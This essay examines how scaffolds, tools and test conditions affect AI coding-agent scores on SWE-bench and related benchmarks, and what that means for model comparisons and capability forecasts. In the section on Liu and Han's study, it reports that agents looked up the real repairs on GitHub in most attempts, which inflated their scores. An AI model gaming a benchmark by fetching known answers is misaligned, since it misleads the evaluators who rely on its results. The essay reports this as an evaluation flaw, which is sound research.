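*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether language models can repair real software. It contains 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python software projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a bug or missing feature, averaging 195 words, and a body of code averaging 438,000 lines. The real repairs changed about 33 lines on average. A model solves a problem if the software passes the project's tests after the model's change.

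No model in 2023 could read that much code at once, so in the original experiments a search program picked files that shared words with the description. The model received those files and wrote a single patch, a file listing the lines to remove and add. It could not open other files or run anything.

The next table shows how OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo performed under these conditions and with two kinds of scaffold. Lite is a subset of 300 simpler problems.

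| What GPT-4 Turbo had | All 2,294 problems | Lite | Average cost per solved problem, Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved files only | 1.31% | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| A plain command line | Not tested | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent | 12.47% | 18.00% | $1.67 |

On the full SWE-bench test, GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 problems without tools and 286 with SWE-agent. Anyone who treated the first result as a measure of what the model could do would have underestimated it by a factor of more than nine.

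Part of the problem was finding the right code. At one common limit on length, the search program retrieved none of the files changed in the real repair in almost half the cases. But even when Jimenez and colleagues showed GPT-4 just the lines near the real change in the right files, it solved only 3.4 per cent of the cases.

Another obstacle was writing a patch that could be applied to the code. Only 27 per cent of GPT-4 Turbo's patches could be, so most attempts failed before any test ran. If the rest had applied and succeeded at the same rate, the score would have been about 4.9 per cent. That estimate is probably too high, since the model may have written valid patches more often for easy problems, yet it is still well below 12.47 per cent. The chance to look around, test a change and try again must therefore have mattered too.

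The bare test also gave a misleading ranking. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved 3.79 per cent of the problems when given retrieved files, nearly three times GPT-4 Turbo's score. With SWE-agent, Claude 3 Opus solved 10.46 per cent, but GPT-4 Turbo solved more. Yang and colleagues had designed SWE-agent around GPT-4 Turbo, which may explain the reversal.

On Lite, giving the model a plain command line raised the number of solved problems from 8 to 33 by adding abilities it had lacked. Switching from the command line to SWE-agent's special commands raised the number to 54 by making existing abilities easier to use. People often confuse these two gains. In their introduction, Yang and colleagues report the second gain as 10.7 percentage points instead of 7 because they compare SWE-agent with a command-line run whose prompt had no worked example.

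Adding a tool can make a model perform worse. When Yang and colleagues gave SWE-agent a search tool that showed one result at a time, as many programs for people do, it scored 12 per cent on Lite, compared with 15.7 per cent with no special search tool. The model tended to page through every result until it had used up its budget or its context window.

Forecasters could have foreseen this missing complement. Jimenez and colleagues mentioned agents as a possible approach in October 2023, and several of them helped build SWE-agent, which appeared in March 2024. A forecaster who read their paper could have known that the low scores came from models without tools, but not how much tools would improve them.

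### Measuring tools in training compute

Ten points on one test may be a bigger achievement than ten points on another. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit in December 2023, based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p, and adding a tool or other improvement raises its score to p*. If a model without the improvement would need compute C′ to score p*, then

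compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Toolformer, for example, is a small model that its developers trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had no such tools, on questions about facts, mathematics and dates, even though GPT-3's training took about 20 times as many arithmetic operations (about 3.1 × 10²³, compared with 1.5 × 10²²). On those questions, adding tools was therefore equivalent to multiplying training computation by more than 20. On translation, the tools brought no significant improvement, so the equivalent multiplier was about 1.

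Davidson and colleagues applied this method to published results for a wide range of techniques. Most of the gains were above 5, and some were above 20. The table gives a selection.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on three kinds of question | 0.1% | 1 |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
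| Choosing among 100 answers with a second model | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | 1 |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible solutions | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 |

The extra training usually took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for the original training, but the compute needed to run the models varied widely. LATS explores up to eight levels of possible solutions, with five options at each level and two model calls per option, for a maximum of 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 calls. With LATS, GPT-3.5 beat an ordinarily prompted GPT-4 on a set of short programming problems, although GPT-4 had been trained with perhaps ten times as much compute.

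A hypothetical example shows when such an agent saves money. Suppose training the large model costs $45 million more than training the small one, and each answer costs 10 cents from the large model and 80 cents from the agent. The agent costs 70 cents more per answer, so it is cheaper overall for up to about 64 million answers. Beyond that the large model is cheaper, so the agent is more economical for demonstrating an ability than for serving the public.

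Davidson and colleagues admit that their individual estimates are uncertain. They ran no experiments of their own, and the developers of a technique may choose tests on which it does well. Some of the large models in their comparisons had also received too little training for their size, which made the techniques look more effective. When they estimated the gain from step-by-step reasoning with a different family of models, it fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. The eighth gave a meaningless result because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

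The measure also gives strange results where extra training hardly helps. If a tool adds 6 points to a score and ten times the training compute adds 10 points, the gain is 10^0.6, or about 4. If ten times the compute adds only 1 point, the same 6-point improvement counts as a gain of 10^6, or a million. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of 1,200,000 for one method on a mathematics test, and they consider some of their figures of this kind implausibly high.

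The most serious limit concerns agents. C′ is undefined when a bare model cannot do a task at all. For example, no amount of training would let a model browse a website without a browser. The survey therefore gives no figure for many of the scaffolds it describes, including one that let GPT-4 carry out chemical experiments, even though a missing complement matters most in these cases.

The survey partly supports the pattern in the opening worked example, where each addition was worth more when the other was present. Step-by-step reasoning helped large models more than small ones, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. A forecaster who measured the benefit of tools on a small model and added it to the benefit of a larger model would have underestimated their combined benefit. But Davidson and colleagues suspect that techniques aimed at the same task overlap,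 making their combined gain much lower than the product of their separate gains.

### Forecasts for simple and elaborate scaffolds

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that people had checked.

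Their simple scaffold had a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and it stopped after 50 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33 per cent with it, and 62.2 per cent with the best public scaffold known to use the same model. Both scaffolds gave the model tools, so the 29-point gap comes entirely from the difference between a simple scaffold and an elaborate one.

To forecast later scores, Pimpale and colleagues first projected how highly people would rate the answers of future models. These ratings, which come from votes between pairs of answers, had risen steadily with release date. If t is the release date and z the rating, the forecast is

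z = ct + d, and score = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b)),

where a, b, c and d come from past results. The second formula draws an S-shaped curve, which keeps the score between 0 and 100 per cent. For low elicitation, they fitted the curve to 17 models in their own scaffold. For high elicitation, they added results from public leaderboards.

A year later, the SWE-bench team tested current models in mini-SWE-agent, and Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8 per cent (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). In December 2025, a more elaborate agent from the software company Sonar had scored 79.2 per cent with the same model (Johnson and Helm, 2026, *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*).

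| | Simple scaffold | Best scaffold | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when the forecast was made | 33% | 62.2% | 29 |
| Forecast for January 2026 | 54% | 87% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, winter of 2025–26 | 76.8% | 79.2% | 2 |

The gap narrowed sharply, although the forecasts implied that it would widen slightly. The forecast was 23 points too low for simple scaffolds and 8 points too high for the best scaffolds. With Anthropic's highest reported score for Claude Opus 4.5 (80.9 per cent), the final gap is 4 points and little else changes.

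Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90 per cent on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, and agents in simple scaffolds to reach it in January 2028. The first date was only slightly early, since the highest company-reported score in April 2026 was 87.6 per cent, according to There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*. By September, ten models had passed 90 per cent in mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold, at least 16 months sooner than forecast. Claude Opus 5 reached 97 per cent, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

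### Why the gap narrowed

The most likely explanation is that newer models do some of what elaborate scaffolds used to do. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their method ignored models trained to reason at length before answering, and that this might make the forecasts too low. Most of the top models in the February 2026 results were of this kind. A model that plans its own work and catches its own mistakes needs less software to prompt it to plan and check. The scaffold, once a complement to the model, seems to have become partly built into it, as the transistor was built into the computer.

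The two simple scaffolds differed, however. Mini-SWE-agent has fewer tools than Pimpale and colleagues' scaffold but may use them better, and the 50-message limit may have cut off some of the earlier attempts. By July 2025, SWE-bench already listed a score of 65 per cent for mini-SWE-agent, 11 points above the forecast for the following January.

The benchmark may also have reduced the gap. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warned that the problems were "increasingly contaminated", meaning models had seen them or their solutions in training. OpenAI also examined the 27.6 per cent of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of these, or about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that could reject correct repairs. A model would probably struggle to score much above 84 per cent without some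 knowledge of the expected answers.

The limited room for scores to differ near a ceiling can't explain most of the fall in the best scaffold's advantage. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the odds of solving a problem (successes divided by failures) were 3.3 times as high in the best scaffold as in the simple one. For Claude Opus 4.5, they were only 1.15 times as high. If we treat 84 per cent as the highest possible score, the ratio still falls from 4.4 to 1.5.

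None of this measures the difference between having tools and having none. The two are confused partly because SWE-bench describes its standard test in mini-SWE-agent as having "No tools", even though a command line lets a model read files, edit them and run almost any program. All 88 results in Vals AI's table come from models with at least that much. So a small gap between scaffolds in 2026 doesn't mean that a model without tools would do nearly as well.

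The choice of scaffold still matters on other tests as well. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also found a smaller gap for a newer model on that harder set of software problems, but Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found differences of up to 28 points for a single model on a test of general office and research tasks.

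## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

Researchers can measure what a scaffold adds by giving one model the same tasks in two scaffolds and comparing the scores. Several teams published such comparisons in 2026. Their results range from no detectable difference to a gap of nearly 48 percentage points.

### Gaps of more than 30 points

The largest gaps come from a public leaderboard, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine tests of programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service, in 21,730 attempts costing about $40,000. On two of the tests, they compared a specialist scaffold, built for that test, with a generalist one in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. The specialist scaffold did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software repairs,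 and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of published research.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) picks out the widest gaps on the leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 per cent of the 50 repairs in SWE-agent and 34 per cent in the generalist scaffold. GPT-5 fell from 46 to 12 per cent, and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, fell by nearly 48 percentage points. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference of 17 repairs out of 50.

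Faults in the software may explain some of it, though. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the logs of 1,634 attempts on three of the tests. In roughly 40 per cent of the failed attempts, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. They also threw out one customer-service scaffold because its instructions contained examples from the test.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), analysed the same leaderboard after it had grown to 18 models. A regression using only the test and the cost of the run explained about 52 per cent of the variation in agents' scores. Adding the agent's scaffold to the regression improved the prediction more than adding its model. In the most extreme cases, a different scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance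 falls about tenfold a year, so that saving was equivalent to roughly two years of progress.

The regression probably understates how much the models contribute. Better models often cost more, so holding cost constant removes part of their advantage. The recorded cost differences may also be too large. Agents resend most of the conversation at every step, and AI companies charge much less for text they have just processed, but according to the leaderboard's page for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, its costs leave out this discount. Gundlach and colleagues add that most of their comparisons are with one generalist scaffold, and that a baseline without tools would have made the other scaffolds look far better.

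### Reruns as a control

A model's score can also vary between runs in the same scaffold. Models usually generate text partly at random, and one different word early in a repair can lead to a different result. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each pairing of a model and a scaffold ten times on SWE-bench Verified, and the spread in scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the pairing.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared changing the scaffold with rerunning the same one. They put seven models through mini-SWE-agent and two full products, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. They reran every model in at least one scaffold, and five of the seven in all three.

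A task flips when an agent solves it in one run and fails it in the other. On the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, the median rerun flipped 13 per cent of the tasks. Changing the scaffold also flipped 13 per cent, while changing the model flipped 26 per cent. The scaffolds also had no reliable strengths of their own. In 12 cases, only one of two scaffolds solved a given task in each of the two runs, and it was the same scaffold both times in only five of those cases.

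On about 445 easier problems, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This is strong evidence that neither scaffold is much better in general, although a single model could do several points better with one than with the other.

A single run can be misleading. In Liu and Han's first run with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another on the easier problems. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a difference that would have been statistically significant on its own. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

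Liu and Han also had to cut the agents off from the internet, because in early runs agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the real repair on GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts. Of those 312 attempts, 96 per cent passed, compared with 71 per cent of the attempts that never went online. Web access can therefore raise a score without making an agent better at repairing software.

*What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) tested four small models in five scaffolds on 413 software problems. A Qwen model solved almost the same number in SWE-agent as in DeepSeek's scaffold, but in each it solved dozens of problems that it failed in the other. If 13 per cent of results flip in a rerun, two runs in the same scaffold would disagree on about 54 of the 413 problems, with about 27 solved only in the first run and 27 only in the second. Much of the apparent difference between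 the scaffolds could therefore be chance.

### Other small differences

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reached a similar conclusion in February 2026 using a different measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results. It tested GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, which proposes several actions at each step and rates them before choosing one.

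METR then resampled its results many times to see how often each product came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, which is no better than chance. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 per cent, so it may have been slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) barely changed its result. However, people usually supervise Claude Code and Codex as they work, and METR's tests had no user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering more help, although nobody was there to reply.

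*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared the AI companies' own scaffolds with deepagents, a scaffold that works with models from many companies. Its 80 tasks came from private software projects and recent programming contests, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

| Model | Company's scaffold | Neutral scaffold | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
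| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |

The averages are close to zero, but the intervals are too wide to show that the scaffolds are equally good. The Opus average also combines two opposite results. Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points worse on the 61 software tasks and 23.7 points better on the 19 contest problems:

(61 × −9.0 + 19 × 23.7) / 80 ≈ −1.2.

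Arjmandi split the tasks this way after seeing the results, so the pattern needs another test.

The scoring of timeouts also affected the result. Arjmandi stopped each run after 20 minutes and scored whatever the agent had written. Opus hit this limit in 32 of 160 runs in the neutral scaffold and in one run in Anthropic's. Eleven of those 32 runs had already produced a correct solution. Counting every timeout as a failure, as an earlier plan specified, would have put Anthropic's scaffold nearly 6 points ahead.

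In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's scores differed by 0 to 8 points between any two scaffolds. The researchers ran each combination only once, so even the 8-point difference could be due to chance.

### Differences in cost

Vats and Golev found a much larger difference in tokens. OpenCode used about 40 times as many per solved task as Goose, another open-source scaffold, although the agents took a similar number of turns. But the Goose figure looks too low. With one model, Goose reported about 28,000 tokens per solved task and solved roughly half the tasks in about 18 turns each. That is only about 750 tokens a turn, which is implausible for an agent that resends its instructions and history every turn. The scaffolds may have counted tokens differently, as Vats and Golev mention.

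Arjmandi made this kind of mistake in an earlier version of the study, counting some of the neutral scaffold's tokens twice. After the correction, the neutral scaffold cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task with Opus and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. The Opus ratio remains uncertain because 58 of the runs have no token record.

Liu and Han's comparison is more reliable because they priced each type of token separately. With one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest, but with some others the difference was less than 10 per cent. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. Yet mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

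### A grid of three models and three scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues ran their own experiment to support the claim that scaffolds often matter more than models. They tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. The minimal scaffold let the conversation history grow and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved scaffold shortened the history, offered fewer tools and explained errors more clearly. The full scaffold also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier point when something went wrong.

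| Scaffold | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across scaffolds | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

Variance measures how far the scores in a row or column lie from their average. GLM-5.1's average is 58.17, so its scores are 5.67 below, 1.67 below and 7.33 above. Squaring these distances and averaging them gives

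(5.67² + 1.67² + 7.33²) / 3 = 29.56.

The average variance across scaffolds is 18.48, which is 7.8 times the average variance across models (2.37). Zhang and colleagues also compared each pair of models in each pair of scaffolds, and the models' order reversed in six of the nine comparisons.

Published reruns give a rough idea of how much of this could be chance. Suppose two runs of the same agent disagree on a share f of n tasks, and each flip is equally likely to favour either run. Each flip changes the difference in score by 100/n points, so the difference between the runs has a variance of

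f × n × (100/n)² = 10,000f / n.

With 100 tasks and a flip rate of 7 per cent, the variance of the difference between two runs' scores is 7. Each run contributes half of that, or 3.5, and averaging two runs halves it again, to 1.75. If three agents were equally good, the variance among their average scores would typically be two thirds of 1.75, or about 1.2.

| Evidence on reruns | Variance expected by chance |
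|---|---|
| 7% of tasks flip, typical of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the easier problems | 1.2 |
| 13% flip, the median on the hardest problems | 2.2 |
| Standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 problems, from Bjarnason and colleagues | 3.8 |

This assumes that flips are independent and that rates from other models and scaffolds apply here. The 13 per cent rate is reasonable even though Zhang and colleagues used mostly easier problems, because a small Qwen model also flipped 13 per cent of the easier set.

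The scaffold variance of 18.48 is about five times the largest of these estimates. All three models also improved at each step, and their average rose by 10 points from the minimal scaffold to the full one. The scaffold effect is therefore almost certainly real. The model variance of 2.37 is within the range that chance could produce, so the experiment doesn't show that any model was better than the others.

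The ratio of 7.8 is therefore not very meaningful. If we subtract the chance variance from both figures, the ratio rises to about 14 with a flip rate of 7 per cent and about 80 with 13 per cent. With the largest estimate, no model variance remains, so the ratio can't be calculated.

The ranking reversals are also weak evidence. Across the three scaffold comparisons, any two models can reverse order only twice or not at all, so three pairs of models can produce at most six reversals. Three equally good models, ranked at random in each scaffold, would produce all six about 47% of the time.

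In Zhang and colleagues' reruns, the two runs of each combination never differed by more than one point. This suggests much less chance variation, in which case the differences between models could be real. But even with a flip rate of 7 per cent, the probability that all nine pairs would be this close is less than one in a thousand. Either their runs were unusually stable or they agreed this closely by chance, so the rates from other studies are a safer guide.

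The choice of models and scaffolds also made a high ratio likely. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose models with nearly equal scores on another leaderboard, and scaffolds that differed in many ways. This fits their claim, which covers only models of similar ability, but it makes the result weak evidence about models in general. In Agents' Last Exam, another test that Liu and Han discuss, scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds with one model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in one scaffold.

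### Why the results differ

These findings are easier to reconcile if we compare the worst scaffold in each study. Liu and Han compared three products that people already use, and METR's own scaffolds had been through years of testing. Zhang and colleagues deliberately built a weak, minimal scaffold, and the leaderboard's generalist scaffold was not designed for software repair. A good scaffold will perform much better than a poor one, even if the best few are almost equally good.

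Even the full scaffold in the grid may have held the models back. GPT-5.4 scored 63.5 per cent in it, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small and almost certainly weaker model, would have scored about 65 per cent in Liu and Han's experiment on a similar mix of easy and hard problems. Zhang and colleagues allowed 50 steps per problem, while Liu and Han allowed 300. In the grid's logs, agents in the minimal scaffold often ran out of steps after finding a plausible repair, and a scaffold that wastes fewer steps matters more when the limit is low.

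A faulty adapter, the code that connects the scaffold to the test, can have an even larger effect. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which the same scaffold and model scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal adapter and 73.4 per cent with a complete one. The adapter alone accounted for the 54-point difference, but someone who saw only the lower score could easily have blamed the scaffold or the model.

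*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on tight limits. Lewis tested the same Qwen model with two versions of a scaffold on 169 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The basic version kept the whole conversation and stopped when it filled the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. The other version shortened old tool results and warned the model when it was repeating itself.

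| Context window in tokens | Solved with the basic version | Solved with the other version |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

The advantage disappeared when the model had a large window. Lewis did not rerun the agents, but chance is unlikely to explain the result in the smallest window, where the version that shortened old results solved 34 problems that the basic version missed and missed only 5 that the basic version solved. Three other models improved in the small window, one of them from 22 solved problems to 53. Because Lewis changed several features together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

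Some scaffolds also suit one model and not another. In Liu and Han's experiment, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points worse than the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B on the easier problems. The model's responses sometimes reached the maximum length and stopped partway. Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit for the affected problems, successful attempts rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This is consistent with their explanation that the cut-off responses lowered OpenCode's score, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant.

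With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest problems and led in both runs. On the easier problems, the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart. A forecaster who had tested OpenCode with only one of these models would have wrongly predicted the direction of its effect with the other.

Even a model setting can change which scaffold looks best. When Liu and Han turned off the reasoning that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writes before it answers, its score on the hardest problems fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent. In Claude Code and OpenCode, the score rose by 2 to 3 points, only about one problem out of 45.

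### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

The gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified has narrowed, probably because newer models do more of the work themselves. If so, stronger models' scores should drop less when a simple scaffold replaces one built for them.

In November 2026, the blogger micjm tested this in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, using data from the finance software company Ramp. Ramp had run 13 models both in their makers' scaffolds and in a generic scaffold with only a command line. Micjm compared how much performance each model lost in the generic scaffold with its score on a general index of model ability. The table gives the three largest and three smallest losses.

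| Model | Ability index | Maker's scaffold | Generic scaffold | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Stronger models tended to lose less, but the evidence is weak. The p-value was 0.051, meaning a relationship at least this strong would appear about one time in twenty if ability made no difference. R squared was 0.304, so ability accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in losses. With only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.85. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same ability score, yet their losses differ by 9 points.

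Liu and Han also found that changing the scaffold made little difference for Anthropic's strongest models. On the 45 hardest problems, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Removing Claude Code's file-editing tools, removing its command line, or using a version from a year earlier each changed Claude Opus 5's result by at most one problem. Ben Sghaier and colleagues, whom they cite, tested 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold with a fixed model. Scores did not improve significantly, but token use nearly doubled.

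Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how part of a scaffold can become unnecessary. It says that scaffolds "encode assumptions about what Claude can't do on its own". Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it neared the end of its context window, so Anthropic's engineers made the scaffold clear the context and start again. They had to reconsider whether the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, needed these resets.

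Zhang and colleagues argue that better models will still need scaffolds, because a model receives the results of its actions and the record of earlier steps only through the scaffold. They also point out that Anthropic has redesigned parts of Claude Code instead of removing them, and that automatic changes to a scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score on a command-line test from 69.7 to 77.0 per cent.

They are right that every agent needs some kind of scaffold, but the very short mini-SWE-agent already returns the results of each command and keeps a history, so their argument doesn't show that strong models need anything more elaborate for ordinary software repairs. The 35 releases suggest that a product can grow more complicated without becoming more accurate. The gain for GPT-5.4 is better evidence for their view, because it came from changing the scaffold around an already strong model.

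Companies may also be making models more dependent on particular scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust the two together, which could give the company an advantage that outside developers would struggle to copy. They have no direct evidence that this has happened. Liu and Han cite a study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when used in another.

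For ordinary software repairs, strong models and elaborate scaffolds appear to be partly substitutes. This is the opposite of the earlier worked example, in which each complement was worth more when the other was present. A forecaster who measures a scaffold's benefit on a weak model and adds it to a stronger model's score will probably forecast too high.

Developers are still adding to their scaffolds for longer work. Anthropic reports that an earlier scaffold for building complete applications improved Claude's results but eventually stopped helping. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026), the replacement gives planning, building and evaluation to separate agents to keep the work coherent over several hours. A stronger model may need less help with an old task, but it makes harder tasks worth attempting, and those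 may need new scaffolds.

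## What capability evaluations leave out and how evaluators allow for it

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, as opposed to what it tends to do or what it is worth. AI companies use these tests to advertise their models and to check before release that a model can't do something dangerous. Whether a test without tools misleads depends on which of three questions somebody wants the score to answer:

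- Which of two models is better? (a comparison)
- What is beyond this model today? (a ceiling)
- What will it do once other people have built around it? (a forecast)

A model's score depends on the scaffold it runs in. To compare two models, evaluators need their scores in the same scaffold. A model's ceiling is its highest score in any scaffold that someone could build today, and testers will have tried only a few of these. Forecasters need the highest score in any scaffold that will exist later, and also some idea of who will use those scaffolds and for what.

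### When a bare test misleads

Critics of testing models without tools argue that tools raise scores, which is well established. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, solved more than nine times as many software problems with SWE-agent as without tools. These critics also assume that evaluators leave tools out, which was common in 2023 but is rarer now.

Testing models without tools distorts a comparison only if tools help some models more than others. If tools added ten points to every model's score, a test without them would still rank the models correctly. In practice the order can change, as it did when GPT-4 Turbo overtook Claude 3 Opus once both had SWE-agent. But a large difference in ability usually remains when the scaffold changes, so the lack of tools is a fairly weak argument against such comparisons.

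Some other faults in a test also have little effect on comparisons between models, because an error that affects every model in the same way mostly cancels out. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the human completion times behind METR's time horizons, which METR had treated as exactly known. Allowing for errors in these times changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move each model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

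The argument is strongest when a score is treated as the limit of what a model can do. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that it failed on that attempt with the scaffold and budget it was given. Anyone who took GPT-4 Turbo's score without a scaffold as its limit was wrong within months. Testing with a good scaffold narrows the gap between a model's score and its capability but can't close it, because somebody may build a better scaffold.

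Estimates of a model's ceiling also become imprecise when the test is too easy. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95 per cent interval was 60 hours, because the model could do nearly all the tasks.

Forecasters also have to assume that the missing complements will arrive in time and still be useful when they do. Tools for AI models have mostly done both, though newer models have made some elaborate scaffolds unnecessary. Complements outside the scaffold are harder to predict.

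### Shared tools and groups of agents

At first, an agent could use only the tools that somebody had connected to its scaffold. Connecting 10 AI products to 100 outside services takes 1,000 separate connectors. With a shared standard, each product and each service needs only one, or 110 in total. Anthropic published such a standard, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. A company that wants agents to use its database writes one small program that lists the available actions, and any compatible agent can then call them. A model can therefore gain tools after its release that no tester could have included in an evaluation.

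Giving an agent more tools does not always help. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench*, a 2026 test with 802 tasks, measures how agents perform as their scaffolds grow. An agent starts with a core set of tools, skills (instructions it can look up) or specialist agents it can hand work to. The testers then add less commonly needed ones in stages, without removing anything or changing the model.

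Agents sometimes got worse at tasks they had already solved when testers expanded the scaffold. The largest fall, 34.7 per cent, came after testers added specialist agents. Salesforce Research calls this "harness-induced forgetting". The model itself has forgotten nothing, but it now has to choose from more actions, find the right skill among many, or decide which agent should do the work. Letting agents learn from experience as the scaffold grew gave mixed results, and the methods that best protected old abilities often made it harder for agents to use the additions.

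An extra complement can therefore have negative value, and a forecaster shouldn't assume that an agent with 500 tools will outperform one with 50.

Large groups of agents can achieve things that a test of one agent would miss. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had found the Navier–Stokes solution in 88 hours. If they all ran throughout, that was 880,000 agent-hours, or about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent.

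If each of n agents independently has a probability p of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a test of a single agent will almost always end in failure, but at least one of 10,000 agents will almost certainly succeed. That success is useful only if somebody can find it among thousands of failures, which is possible when a computer can check the answers, as it can with some proofs.

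The formula explains at most part of the Navier–Stokes result, because agents can also share partial results. Nobody has published a comparison with one agent given the same total computing time, so we don't know how much using a group helped. People may have contributed too. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

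### People working with models

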